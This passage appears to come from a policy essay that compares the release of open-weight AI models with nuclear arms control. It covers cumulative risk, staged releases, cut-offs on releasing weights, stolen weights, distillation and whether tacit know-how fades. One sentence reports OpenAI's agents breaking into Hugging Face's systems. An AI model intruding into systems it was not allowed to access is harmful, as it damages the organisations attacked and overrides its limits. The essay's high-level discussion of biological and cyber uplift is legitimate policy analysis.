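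Measuring marginal risk is sensible for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of 20 releases raised the total risk by 5 percent, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise the risk to more than two and a half times its original level. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning without the figures. A regulator would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk added by each release.

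Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos adds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

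Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, reconsidered their cyber risks after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities became public in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the risks of AI hacking had started to materialise. But he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were fixing the flaws.

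Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let poorer countries and smaller organisations study AI, adapt it to their own languages and have some say in how it develops. Keeping every capable model closed would leave decisions about its development to a few companies and governments. This argument about power is harder to settle by testing, because an estimate of how much a model helps attackers doesn't determine how much concentration of power is worth accepting to keep that help from them.

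Supporters of open release also argue that old models lose importance. This is plausible for hacking, because defenders can fix the flaws that an old model can find. It is less convincing for biology, because correct advice on growing a pathogen still works after a better model appears. People can also make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools or further training.

The two sides agree more on procedure than on principle. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also propose suspending a release if the model crosses certain danger thresholds, and setting those thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones. An open-weight developer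 has thus endorsed testing before release, though it would still judge the results itself.

### A cut-off for weights

A rule requiring tests before future releases would not affect open models already in circulation. It would resemble the production cut-off that Eisenhower offered in 1956, which left existing bombs in place.

A forbidden public release would be easier to detect than a secret reactor. A reactor can run for years before anyone finds it, but a developer that wants the public to use its model has to tell people where to download it. Detection would still come too late, because one release would make the model available to everyone and inspectors could not recover the copies. A cut-off between large nuclear powers, by contrast, could still work despite a small secret reactor.

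Old models may also become less important over time, unlike old plutonium. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, and open models have since far surpassed it. If governments had limited releases in 2023, the models already released would now matter much less than the ones the limits had stopped. A rule that begins after the first truly dangerous release would achieve less, especially if the danger is biological.

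Like the cut-off, a limit on open releases might favour those already ahead, in this case the developers of closed models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Chinese companies could reasonably see a ban on capable open models as a way to protect their American competitors. But open models spread across borders, so the Singapore Consensus describes managing their risks as an area of mutual interest.

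American policy has not yet gone in this direction. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open ones.

### Stolen weights and distillation

The weights of a closed model can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some of the necessary protections, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years to put in place.

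Careful accountants may eventually notice stolen plutonium because the stockpile shrinks, whereas copying model weights leaves the original intact, so only computer logs or an informant might reveal the theft. Even if the thief keeps the copy secret and the model does not become open, its developer can no longer control how the thief uses it.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, does not require access to the original model's weights. The resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. A developer can limit distillation by restricting who uses its service, but a useful service has to produce outputs. Bengio and colleagues describe early methods for telling whether one model derives from another. These methods might help identify a culprit, but they could not withdraw an imitation that someone had already published.

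### Whether know-how can fade

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could be partly lost, although people often describe it as permanent. Drawing on the history of weapon programmes and designers' recollections, they argued that much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that it exists in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

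The wartime bomb project supports their view. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

Nautilus describes contrary evidence from the 1960s, when the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but they did not have to cast the metal, machine the parts or assemble a device. Christopher Ford, a former American official quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, thought that even a country that had once built the bomb could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapon design after a long absence. *Irreversibility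 and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament harder to reverse.

AI researchers write down much more of what they know. Physics Today quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files. Published weights fit this definition. O'Brien and colleagues also released their code and data, so a team that had never met them could repeat most of their work.

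Some of the skill is still tacit. Engineers learn partly from experience how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some groups may currently be unable to retrain a language model. If every large training run stopped for 20 years, some of this skill would probably disappear.

Models can also store some of the practical knowledge that experts used to pass on in person. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in dangerous biology. Answering such questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, but a novice who can consult such a model may need fewer years of training with an expert.

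A model that can do research weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument further, because it can continue the work after people stop. O'Brien and colleagues had one language model list the terms for their filter and another write test questions. Maiwald and colleagues used language models to write and debug code and to check their results against the data. If governments banned AI research and waited for the experts to retire, anyone with a stored copy of such a model and enough chips could resume part of the work.

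Some of the know-how needed to run released models could still be lost, because the models need chips. Chips wear out within years, and the factories that make them depend on skills that workers learn on the job. If those factories closed for a generation, the weights and papers would survive, but people would have to relearn how to make the chips.
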